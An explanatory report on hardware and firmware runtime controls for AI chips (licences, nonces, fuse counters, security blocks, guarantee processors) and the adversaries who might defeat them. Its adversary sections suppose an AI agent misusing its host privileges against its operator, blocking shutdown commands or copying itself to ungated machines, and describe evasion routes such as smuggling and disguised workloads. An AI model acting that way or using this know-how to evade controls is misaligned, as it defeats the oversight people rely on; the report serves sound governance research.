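# Hardware-embedded runtime controls for AI inference chips: what firmware can and cannot enforce

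## The layers beneath an AI model and who controls them

Hardware-embedded runtime controls are mechanisms in the firmware or circuits of an AI chip that stop, slow or time-limit unauthorised computation. The chips are accelerators, processors such as GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out the arithmetic of AI models. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's controllers and starts and manages the hardware. Companies use accelerators to train models and then for inference, which is running a trained model to produce output such as a chatbot's answer or a computer program.

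In most proposals, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a signed message that permits a certain amount of computation. The private key that signs licences is held by an authoriser, which might be a regulator or several states acting under a treaty. The operator is whoever physically holds and runs the chip. Proponents hope to make smuggled chips useless and give governments a way to enforce agreements about AI. Much of this is still at the design stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those a treaty would need most, including enforcement built into the chip, were also the least mature.

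The value of a runtime control depends on who can change the layer it sits in and who can change the layers around it.

### From the application to the circuits

Suppose someone asks an online chatbot to summarise a contract. The application adds its own instructions to the question and sends the text to the serving software, the program that runs the model and shares the accelerators among many users. The serving software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns these into arrays of numbers, and uses a driver to have the accelerator process them. The accelerator is housed in an ordinary computer called the host, and part of the driver runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the host's operating system. Commands travel from the host to the accelerator over a cable or circuit board.

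Firmware controls the chip's internal operation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this is organised on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, by instrumenting the open-source parts of the driver and intercepting calls to the closed parts. The H100 has several small controllers alongside its arithmetic circuits. One of them, the GPU System Processor, handles start-up and resource allocation, and communicates only with the kernel driver. Other makers divide the work similarly. In the chip that *M100* (2026) describes, which is built to automotive safety requirements, the serving software and driver run on general-purpose host cores, while firmware on the accelerator's own cores issues instructions to the compute blocks.

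| Layer | Its part in the request | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Adds instructions, sends the text | The tenant (a customer who rents computing from the operator); a model working as an agent, if it may edit files or run code |
| Serving software | Groups requests and runs the model | Tenant or operator; an agent with access to the host |
| Driver and operating system | Pass commands to the accelerator | Operator, or a tenant who rents a whole machine; an agent with enough privileges |
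| Firmware | Starts the chip, manages its resources, could check a licence | Manufacturer, through its signing key; the operator decides when to install a version |
| Circuits | Do the arithmetic | Manufacturer, before fabrication; afterwards only someone who physically alters the chip |

One company may fill several of these roles. A large AI developer with its own data centres is both tenant and operator, whereas a start-up may rent everything.

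Without special protection, the prompt, the answer and the model itself are unencrypted in the host's memory, where anyone with enough privileges can read them, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. In ordinary operation, the host's administrators can also read and write the H100's control registers, the settings that govern how the chip behaves. A rule in the serving software or the driver may therefore restrict a tenant, but it does little to restrict the operator, who controls the host. Firmware is the first layer that limits what the operator can do, even though the operator's own machine delivers it. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA bundles firmware for the GPU System Processor with its driver releases, and the host loads it onto the chip at start-up. The chip checks the firmware's signature and does not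 run an altered copy.

A model can affect less of the system than an operator can, though possibly more than its users expect. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) assumes an AI agent that can execute code, rewrite the small programs it runs on the GPU and interact with the operating system. The agent cannot alter the circuits, and Ma and Forzani give it no software interface to the controls built into them.

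The authoriser does not need to be able to change any layer, because its power comes from the key. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how to govern AI agents after release, calls the key "the locus of governance authority".

### Prefill, decode and the case for control at runtime

An accelerator answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in a single pass and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that later steps don't have to recompute them. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the entire cache from memory at each step. A 2,000-token prompt with a 300-token answer therefore takes one prefill pass and 300 decode steps. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) explains that prefill is compute-bound because the arithmetic for all the input tokens limits its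 speed. Decode is memory-bound because each token needs little arithmetic, so the time goes to fetching the cache. For the user, prefill is the wait for the first word, and decode determines how fast the rest appear.

A control meant to slow a chip down has to account for both prefill and decode. In Ma and Forzani's simulations of an NVIDIA A100, cutting the capacity of the chip's shared cache to an eighth reduced prefill performance by up to 80% but had little effect on decode. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond greatly reduced decode performance but had little effect on prefill. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes how some operators also give each phase its own pool of accelerators. A given chip may therefore run only decode, and a control tuned to prefill would have little effect on it.

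Serving also lacks the clear beginning and end of a training run. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, in which new requests join the work in progress without waiting for others to finish. At any moment, a chip is processing a changing mix of many people's requests, so there is no single job for an authority to approve in advance.

Legal compute thresholds have mostly applied to training rather than inference. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that neither threshold imposes any duty on inference, although developers can make up for less training by using more computation when the model runs. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that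 takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that samples many answers or reasons at greater length.

Export controls apply to the chips themselves, but at the point of sale. Once a chip has left the country, officials cannot reliably tell who has it or what it is being used for, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips stayed in a Malaysian data centre long enough to satisfy inspectors, then went to China.

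A runtime control leaves a chip at full speed until there is a reason to limit it, whereas permanently weakening every exported chip would also stop legitimate buyers from running advanced models. The control cannot depend on a remote "off" command, because a smuggled chip may be in a shielded room with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless fresh permission keeps arriving.

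### The proposals of 2024

Proposals of this kind became more frequent after October 2023, when the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips and asked for hardware-based solutions that might qualify some chips for an exemption. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers responded with CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. They estimated that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years, and suggested that an early version could be delivered through firmware updates in the meantime.

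Ten days later the research institute RAND published a related paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024). It examined two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips, the attacks each might face and the possible defences. One was offline licensing, in which the chip can check a licence without contacting anyone. The other was the "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data at high speed only with one another, which makes it hard to combine many groups into a large training cluster.

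Neither report set out a licensing design in engineering detail. A few months later, Petrie (2024) did so in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, aiming for the simplest version that a manufacturer could send to chips already in use. Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and inferred from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 already had the essential security features. It was less clear how much spare secure memory the chip had for recording used licences.

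### Signatures, nonces, fuses and counters

These designs rely on standard cryptography and chip engineering, including digital signatures. A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The example licence in Petrie's firmware design grants one chip 10^15 clock cycles, which is a little under eight days of running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. An operator who changed the figure to 10^16 would invalidate the signature. Taking the chip apart would not help the operator forge a new signature, because the chip needs only the public key.

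An operator might still present the same licence every week, because a genuine signature does not prove that a message is new. A nonce, a number used once, prevents this. The chip generates a random number, the authoriser signs a licence that contains it, and the chip accepts only that licence. If the chip has just issued the number 58213, it rejects last week's licence for 90417. Real nonces are much longer. A fresh 128-bit nonce has a chance of about 1 in 10^25 of matching any of 36 trillion earlier ones, by the estimate in Petrie's 2025 paper.

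Alternatively, the chip can keep a record of the licences it has used, in memory that the operator cannot restore to an earlier state. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because someone can save a copy of its contents and restore it later. Fuse memory consists of tiny elements that each store one bit and are permanently altered by an electric pulse. NVIDIA, for example, burns a unique identity key into the fuses of every H100 during manufacture. A row of fuses can also serve as a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase. A chip whose counter is at 7 rejects licence 7 and all earlier ones, but accepts licence 8.

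A chip has a limited number of fuses, and Petrie guessed that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would cover weekly licences for less than two years, while daily licences over five years would need about 2,000. Random nonces avoid the shortage but require an exchange of messages with the authoriser for each licence. A counter lets the operator receive licences in advance, which is convenient but also makes stockpiling possible.

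Chipmakers already sell security features built from the same elements. Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature. Attestation is a report, signed by the chip, that identifies the chip and the software it started with. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated region of a processor whose code and data the operator's software cannot read or change.

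### What "hardware" control can mean

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts some mechanisms as hardware-enabled even if they need only new firmware or drivers, without changes to the chip's design. But who can defeat a control depends a good deal on whether it is implemented in updatable firmware, in fixed circuits, or in a separate processor that supervises the accelerator.

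Petrie's 2024 design puts the rule in firmware, so the manufacturer can add it to chips already sold and fix it when someone finds a flaw. But anyone who steals the manufacturer's signing key, or has influence over its staff, can remove the rule. Petrie also concedes that the design remains open to physical attack without new hardware. A cheaper variant would have firmware use the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already contain. Ansari's hardware survey rates this the weakest option against a determined adversary, because engineers built those counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware interfaces.

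The 2025 design builds the rule into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip would each check licences independently, and each would control a simple but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy roughly 0.5% of an H100. The authoriser's public key is wired in, so no update can replace it. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. But the design requires a new generation of chips, and a mistake in the wiring would be permanent. Ansari adds that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

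The central idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a separate processor that supervises the accelerator. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a check that nobody could bypass without ruining the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and for rules that decision-makers could change without retooling the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls the component a guarantee processor and proposes that it support verifiable claims about what the accelerator has done and will do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats integrating the processor with a new chip and retrofitting it to an existing one as separate engineering options. In the version that Ansari reviews, the processor sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every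 instruction and data transfer to and from the accelerator. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single successful attack on it defeats the whole control. Ansari found no published work on how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic passed through a supervisor.

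## Which threats a control below the software addresses

Firmware licences, wired-in security blocks and guarantee processors are all kinds of execution gate, a check that computation must pass before a chip performs it at full speed, or at all. Their designers put the gate below the software in order to stop unauthorised inference. The reasoning has five premises:

1. Isolation: the people and programs that control the software cannot change the gate.
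2. Coverage: all useful computation passes through the gate.
3. Signal: the gate receives a trustworthy signal of when to close.
4. Authoriser: whoever signs the licences is honest and reachable.
5. Scarcity: too few chips without gates exist elsewhere to matter.

"Unauthorised" computation has to mean computation that the authoriser's rules forbid. If it meant only computation without a valid signature, the conclusion would be true almost by definition, and the control would count as successful even when a chip ran on a fraudulent but correctly signed licence.

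### Why the argument needs all five premises

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that regulators have banned. If isolation fails, one of its administrators switches the gate off. If coverage fails, its engineers move the work to parts of the chip that the gate does not control. Petrie lists this among the possible attacks on embedded security blocks, and recommends auditing the chip's physical layout to check that several blocks gate every path for computation and data. If the signal fails, the gate stays open because nothing distinguishes the banned model from a permitted one. If the authoriser is corrupt, or a thief has copied its key, the company gets a valid licence. If ungated chips are plentiful, the company rents some of those instead, so even a gate that works as designed does not stop it.

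If a gate closes only on command, the company can keep running the chips by cutting the connection to the authoriser. Cutting the connection does stop the banned model if the gate closes unless fresh licences arrive, but an ordinary network failure would then also stop every hospital and bank that uses the same kind of chip. Petrie proposes making each licence last long enough, perhaps several days, for the authoriser to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. Anyone misusing a running chip could therefore continue until its last licence runs out. A thief would gain less from the longer licences, because in Petrie's design the remaining allowance of computation returns to zero whenever the chip is powered on, so a stolen chip that has been unplugged needs a new licence before it will run.

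An argument that depends on five premises can be weak even if each premise is fairly safe. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, there would be only a 59% chance that all five held. In practice they are not independent, because a government that seizes a data centre has physical access to the gates, can ignore the authoriser and may have other chips of its own.

Placing a control below the software helps most with isolation, because signed firmware constrains even the host's administrators. It also helps somewhat with coverage, since every program has to use the same circuits, while a check inside one serving program misses work that runs in another. It does nothing to make the authoriser honest. It may even weaken the signal, because a computation's purpose is clearer from the prompts and customer's name in the application than from the commands and memory transfers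 that firmware handles. If the gate requires new circuits, scarcity will be weaker for years, until gated chips have replaced the old ones.

### How far an adversary will go

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around an on-chip mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company that is evading a regulation. Chip security usually aims to protect users from people who want to steal their secrets or take over their programs, according to O'Gara and colleagues. With a runtime control, the user may be the attacker, and has the chip on the premises. Small-scale precedents exist, such as the multiplayer video games CNAS mentions, which rely on a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating.

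CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will commit substantial resources but want to keep the attempt secret. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

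Whether an attacker is covert or open matters more for the design than the attacker's budget. Against a covert attacker, CNAS thinks it could be enough to make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves permanent traces, if inspectors can occasionally examine them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that cheating is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a firm stands to make $50 million from forbidden inference and would lose $1 billion in fines and contracts if inspectors found out. A 10% chance of detection would deter it, because its expected loss would be $100 million, but a 4% chance would not, because the expected loss would be only $40 million. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every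 violation, but someone has to be able to impose the billion-dollar loss. An openly adversarial state has already accepted the penalties, so traces on its chips will not restrain it, and the mechanism has to withstand the attack itself.

Petrie's main adversary is a clandestine project outside any government, with a budget of about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips at scale. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Spread over 10,000 chips, the budget comes to $100,000 per chip. If comparable ungated chips sold for less than that, the project would do better to buy them, so the threat model assumes that such chips are scarce. Petrie treats a nation state that openly tries to unlock its chips as the more ambitious case, because the state may have helped design or make the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the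 cryptography.

The figure of 10,000 suits training better than inference. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers typically train their largest systems on more than 100,000 H100s, so a few dozen unlocked chips would be of little use for training at that scale. But they could run a trained model for a small group of users, which may be all that someone planning a cyberattack needs.

Ansari instead sorts adversaries by resources, into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and sets a different standard for each. For firms and non-state groups, getting around the control should cost more than complying with it. For states, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material. The standard for states suits one that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to keep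 it, but it is much less effective against one that has left the agreement or never joined. CNAS's classification makes this distinction clear, while a ranking by resources obscures it.

### Six adversaries

The table lists the premise that each adversary most threatens. A control can face several adversaries at once, and some adversaries threaten more than one premise.

| Adversary | Starting position | Premise under most strain | What the gate can still do |
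|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or smuggler | Has the chip, has no right to a licence | Signal: the authoriser must find out that the chip has changed hands | Stop the chip once licences cease |
| Remote intruder with administrator rights | Controls the host from a distance | Signal: the chip already holds its rightful operator's licence | Keep its limits in place despite the intruder |
| Firm quietly breaking a rule | Has the chip lawfully, fears exposure | Signal: forbidden work can resemble permitted work | Cap the total amount of computation |
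| State openly holding the chips | Has the chips and specialist laboratories, does not fear exposure | Isolation: the state can attack the circuits directly | Make unlocking slow and costly |
| AI agent with wide access to its host | Can run code and change settings, cannot touch the chip | Signal: someone must detect the misbehaviour and get a command through | Keep the limit out of the agent's reach |
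| Authoriser who abuses the power | Holds the signing key | Authoriser: the honesty of the key's holder | Nothing; the gate enforces the abuse |

Theft is the simplest case. The owner reports the loss, the authoriser signs no more licences for the stolen chips, and they stop working once their existing licences run out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licences for this purpose, particularly for exports to countries where theft or onward sale is likely, because licensing reduces the value of a stolen or diverted chip.

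Smuggling through a front company is harder to stop. The Malaysian shell company that reportedly bought 2,400 chips looked like an ordinary customer until the chips left for China. Under a licensing scheme, it could have kept requesting licences from Malaysia and forwarding them to China. The cryptographic checks would have passed, because every licence would have been genuine and used on the chip it named, but the authoriser would not have known that the chips had moved. CNAS therefore says that on-chip mechanisms need support from a system that tracks who owns data-centre AI chips, with inspections where necessary.

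A control below the software gives only partial protection against a remote intruder. With administrator rights, the intruder can rewrite the serving software and replace the driver, but cannot load altered firmware onto a chip that checks signatures. The gate therefore survives a break-in that would defeat any rule in the software. But the intruder may have no reason to attack the gate, because the victim's chips already have valid licences and the intruder's inference runs under them. If a licence permits a fixed amount of computation, the victim may notice it running out early, but the gate does not distinguish stolen use from legitimate use. An intruder who wants to sabotage the data centre could block the licence renewal requests, which would cause the victim's own gates to shut it down. Petrie's security goals cover this kind of misuse by requiring that nobody can exploit the security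 blocks to prevent legitimate computation.

A firm that quietly breaks a rule has valid licences and keeps the chips in its own building. Ansari expects commercial adversaries to rely mostly on logical rather than physical attacks: altering firmware where secure boot is weak, exploiting mistakes in the licence check, or restructuring work so that it no longer looks like the forbidden activity. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can deal with altered firmware, and careful engineering can deal with mistakes in the licence check. Neither prevents restructured work, because the firm doesn't tamper with the firmware or the licence check. On physical attacks, Ansari cites RAND's 2024 report, which found that the H100's security features were meant for customers sharing a cloud and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

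Such a firm might also avoid gated chips altogether. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI models, in breach of the company's terms. CNAS would put its mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, and would put limited versions on consumer GPUs only if those came under export controls. This keeps the burden on the public small, since O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. It also leaves consumer GPUs available as a substitute, though they are slower and harder to connect in large numbers.

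A state that openly holds the chips can attack the isolation directly. Specialist laboratories can examine and edit the circuits of an individual chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time, even for a very capable state, and worries more about interference during design or manufacture, which could copy the same weakness into an entire production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. The evidence so far does not support much confidence either way. CNAS says commercial versions of the relevant security features are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, while the designs meant to do better have not yet faced such an attacker.

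A state may also have chips that the authoriser never controlled. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and in 2023 only Samsung and Intel also produced at that level, so a few allied governments could require a gate on nearly every new one. China is investing heavily to escape its dependence on these producers. In the literature that Ansari reviews, assessments of its progress range from "generations behind" in key segments to domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. In one game-theoretic model from the same literature, very strict export controls can speed up the growth of the rival's own chip industry. A mandatory gate could plausibly have the same effect, since it gives buyers a reason to prefer a supplier who leaves it out.

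Older chips are the other source of ungated computing. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If every new chip had a gate from a certain date, that growth continued and nobody retired an old chip, the total would be about 28 times larger after four years, and the ungated share would have fallen from 100% to about 3.6%. That drop might be enough for a rule meant to keep a country from competing at the frontier. But the absolute amount of ungated computing would be the same as on the first day, and it could do more each year as models became more efficient. The falling percentage would therefore help much less with a rule meant to keep anyone from running a particular dangerous model.

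An AI agent is in some ways the adversary that controls below the software are best suited to, because it attacks through software. Ma, Forzani and colleagues observe that ordinary access control assumes an accountable person is behind every process, so a program gets that person's permissions. This assumption fails for an agent, because an honest employee may launch it with broad privileges and it may then use them against the employee's wishes, which makes it an insider threat. Ma and colleagues point out that licensing schemes have the same weakness, since they check whether the user is entitled to the chip, and in this case the user is. The throttling controls that they propose are out of the agent's reach.

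These controls still need a way to detect when they should be used, which Ma and colleagues treat as a separate research problem with two possible solutions. A classifier on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour, which would keep the whole process in hardware, but this depends on progress in understanding what goes on inside models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a command from outside. The chip would have to verify the command cryptographically to reject forgeries, but verification cannot ensure that a real command arrives, and the agent or a human accomplice might try to block it. With a dead man's switch, a blocked message stops the chip, but only when the current licence expires. Under Petrie's example licence of just under eight days, an agent that misbehaved on the first morning could keep running for about another week.

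Ma and colleagues allow a human adversary physical access to the chip, alone or working with the model, but assume that neither can alter the on-chip circuits. Petrie treats physical alteration as one of the main dangers and uses thousands of blocks to make it impractical. Ma and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for an agent acting alone in a guarded data centre, but much less reasonable once a capable laboratory is helping. Even if the assumption holds, the control gives no protection if the agent can copy itself to ungated machines.

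Better isolation and coverage weaken five of the six adversaries, but they leave the victims of the sixth, an abusive authoriser, with no way to escape the control. Ansari warns that remote disablement would give the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone who imports them.

### Whether software would be enough

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, has objected that software or firmware alone may serve many of the same purposes as hardware controls. The objection is strong when the people under suspicion do not control the software. A cloud provider does not need new hardware to stop a customer, because its controls run on systems the customer cannot change. As Ansari notes, providers already routinely suspend accounts and restrict access to accelerators. The provider also has better information than is available on the chip, since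 it knows who is paying, how many chips they are using and for how long.

This stops working when the customer moves to a provider in a more permissive country, or when the suspect owns the machines. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues for hardware because of the second problem. Some purely mathematical methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, could in theory let a developer prove facts about a computation without special chips, but IFP calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. It argues that without a foundation in hardware, there are many cheap ways to tamper with security and monitoring.

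IFP's reply answers the software half of Heim's objection better than the firmware half. Signed firmware already relies on hardware, because the chip checks the signature before it runs the code. Against a remote intruder or an AI agent, neither of which can physically tamper with the chip, well-made firmware may isolate a rule about as well as fixed circuits. Extra hardware is worthwhile mainly against people with physical access to the chip: the determined smuggler, Petrie's billion-dollar project and the openly hostile state.

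Firmware can also add a gate to chips already in use, which new circuits cannot. But an update only helps if the operator installs it, and a smuggler has good reason not to. CNAS suggests avoiding this problem in the short term by putting an early form of the licence into chips' firmware before they are shipped to countries with a high risk of diversion.

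## Execution gating: stopping or slowing computation on the chip

An execution gate tests a condition, such as whether the chip holds a valid licence with some allowance left, and stops or slows computation if the test fails. The slowdown can range from mild to severe. Designs differ in what they test, how they restrict computation, and how many copies of the gate they put on each chip.

A power switch also stops computation, but it is controlled by whoever runs the building, so an outside authority cannot rely on it against the operator. Service resumes fully when power returns, whereas a licence-based gate still blocks computation after a restart if the chip has no valid licence.

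Software access rules act further from the chip's computation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one example, Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce company MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, one agent or an entire company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. The agent loses access to services that require credentials, but the accelerator can still run at full speed. The switch doesn't affect copies of the same model on other people's machines.

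Export rules can lead chipmakers to build a permanent performance limit into a chip. Nobody can later lift that limit for a hospital that gains approval or tighten it for a firm that loses approval, whereas an execution gate allows both changes.

### Where the gate can sit

An accelerator normally runs whatever commands reach it. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) puts a gate in front of one and tests it with a language model. The test hardware is a Zynq-7020, a small chip that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The processor starts each job with twelve writes to the accelerator's registers. These specify the matrix sizes and the locations of the inputs, the weights (the model's learned numbers) and the output. The last write is the start signal.

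A gate that checks each write separately can let through a job that nobody approved. Suppose one approved job processes confidential data and puts the result in a private buffer, while another processes public data and puts the result in a shared buffer. Hostile software could combine writes from the two jobs into a third that puts confidential results in the shared buffer, and each write would still pass the check. In El-Hadedy's software model, a gate that checked one write at a time allowed jobs mixed from two approved ones.

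WADJET holds the whole job until the check is complete. A separate authority encrypts the full list of writes together with a sequence number. The gate checks that nobody has altered the list and that the number is higher than any it has accepted before. It then marks the approval as used and makes the twelve writes itself. In El-Hadedy's tests on the test hardware, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or repeated. El-Hadedy also proved from the circuit description that the release path works correctly for every possible input.

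The check adds about 10 microseconds to the start of each job. One pass through the test model takes 210 jobs, so the check adds about 2 milliseconds per pass. A model makes one pass for each token it generates. If a data-centre chip produced a token every 20 milliseconds and had the same overhead, it would lose about a tenth of its speed.

WADJET is good evidence that a gate can work with an unmodified accelerator, but it protects a machine's owner from faulty or hostile software running on it. El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope and assumes that trusted parties control the key, the reset and the FPGA's configuration. Someone who has smuggled the chip may control the reset and the configuration. The approval also fixes where the accelerator reads the weights from but not which weights are stored there, so a forbidden model whose matrices had the right sizes could run under approvals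 meant for a permitted one.

Earlier designs check the whole task elsewhere, with different drawbacks. CAGE and StrongBox use trusted software on the processor, and that software must handle every task without error. Graviton uses the GPU's own command processor, which requires the manufacturer to change the GPU. Its prototype only emulated that change in software.

A more general obstacle is that gates on the chip need the manufacturer's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that when one chip both runs AI work and checks it, improving security may mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, against the manufacturer's commercial interest. Security experts interviewed for the paper often recommended reserving a region of the chip for security alone, because a single-purpose region is simpler to protect. The other option is separate hardware, such as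 the guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposals.

| Where the gate sits | What it stops | What gets past it | Where one failure defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (Petrie, 2024) | All work once the allowance runs out | Forbidden work under a valid licence | The usage meter, the check on the meter, the halt, the signing keys |
| The path into the accelerator (El-Hadedy) | Altered, mixed or repeated jobs | A forbidden model stored where a permitted one should be | The gate's key, its reset, any second route to the registers |
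| Circuits spread across the chip (Petrie, 2025) | All work once the allowance runs out, even if some blocks fail | Forbidden work under a valid licence; work on routes that have no blocks | The authoriser's key, a flaw that all the blocks share |
| The memory system (Ma and Forzani) | Nothing completely; it slows language models | Work that can wait | The signal that sets the level of slowdown |

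### The firmware halt

In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the chip subtracts clock cycles from its licence's allowance as it runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for an unused licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computation until a new licence arrives. An operator can store several licences in advance to avoid an interruption each time one runs out.

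A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie chose cycles as the unit because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks its running time. A chip probably also has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. The unit greatly affects how long a licence lasts. Petrie's example licence for 10^15 cycles lasts nearly eight days. A forum discussion, *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, imagines authorisation codes for 10^15 floating-point operations, which an H100 can complete in about a second.

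A cycle count measures how long a chip has run but doesn't identify what it ran. Petrie sees this as an advantage for a first version, because a licence check that treats all work alike is expected to be simpler to build than NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining. That restriction, which applied to some of its GPUs, had to distinguish mining from other work.

Firmware manages the arithmetic circuits but does not do the arithmetic itself, so stopping computation depends on the meter counting correctly, the firmware comparing the count with the allowance often enough, and the order to stop taking effect. To protect the meter, Petrie proposes taking several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Petrie suggests tying the comparison to an operation that the chip must perform often and that an attacker would find hard to disable. On the order to stop, Petrie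 says only that the defence will depend on the implementation. This is a significant gap, because an accurate meter is useless if the chip can keep computing after the allowance reaches zero.

Petrie accepts some weakness against physical attacks because they may need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This reasoning is sound for a smuggler who wants to resell chips in bulk, but less reassuring for a well-equipped laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips for inference. A firmware mistake would be worse, since one discovery could unlock every chip running the same version.

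### Falling back to 1%

An expired licence can slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes an offline licensing scheme from RAND's 2024 report in which a GPU drops to 1% of its computational performance when its licence expires. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 6 seconds would take 10 minutes, and the 2,400 chips in the reported Malaysian smuggling case would together do the work of 24.

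A fallback to slow operation could disrupt a lawful operator less than a halt. A long computation could continue slowly while the operator completed a late renewal, instead of failing and having to restart. A commercial chatbot would still be unusable at that speed, so the operator would have nearly as much reason to renew as after a halt.

Unlike a halted chip, a slowed chip can still compute. A hundred chips running at 1% speed together match the output of one unrestricted chip, which may be enough for someone willing to wait. Slowing the chip also does nothing to protect the licence check. If a single piece of firmware decides when to slow it, an attacker can look for weaknesses in the same places as with a halt.

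RAND compared the scheme with Intel On Demand, a product that activates features already present in a processor. Ansari repeats the comparison and describes the product as commercially viable. Intel On Demand shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on later permission. But Intel was withholding optional features from ordinary business customers, who had little reason to break into their own processors. RAND's scheme would withhold the chip's main function, sometimes from people who had smuggled the chip, so Intel's product provides little evidence of how well the scheme would resist tampering.

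### Thousands of gates on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to remove the single points of failure by building the gate into the chip thousands of times. Each security block keeps its own allowance, which rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its small but necessary function.

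For example, if that function is sending data left or right, the block reads the first bit of each packet's address to choose the direction. When the block stops, the packets do not arrive, and any calculation that needs them comes out wrong or does not finish.

#### The cost in transistors

Nearly all of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates (the elementary circuits of digital electronics, unrelated to execution gates). At four transistors per logic gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator can be very small, with as few as 70 transistors in one published design. For an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the sum is:

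- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

The sum leaves out the difficulty of fitting the blocks into the chip. Signals must cross each stage of a chip before the next clock tick, so an extra circuit on a tightly timed route could make them late. Petrie suggests placing the blocks on routes with time to spare, but accepts that they could complicate the physical design.

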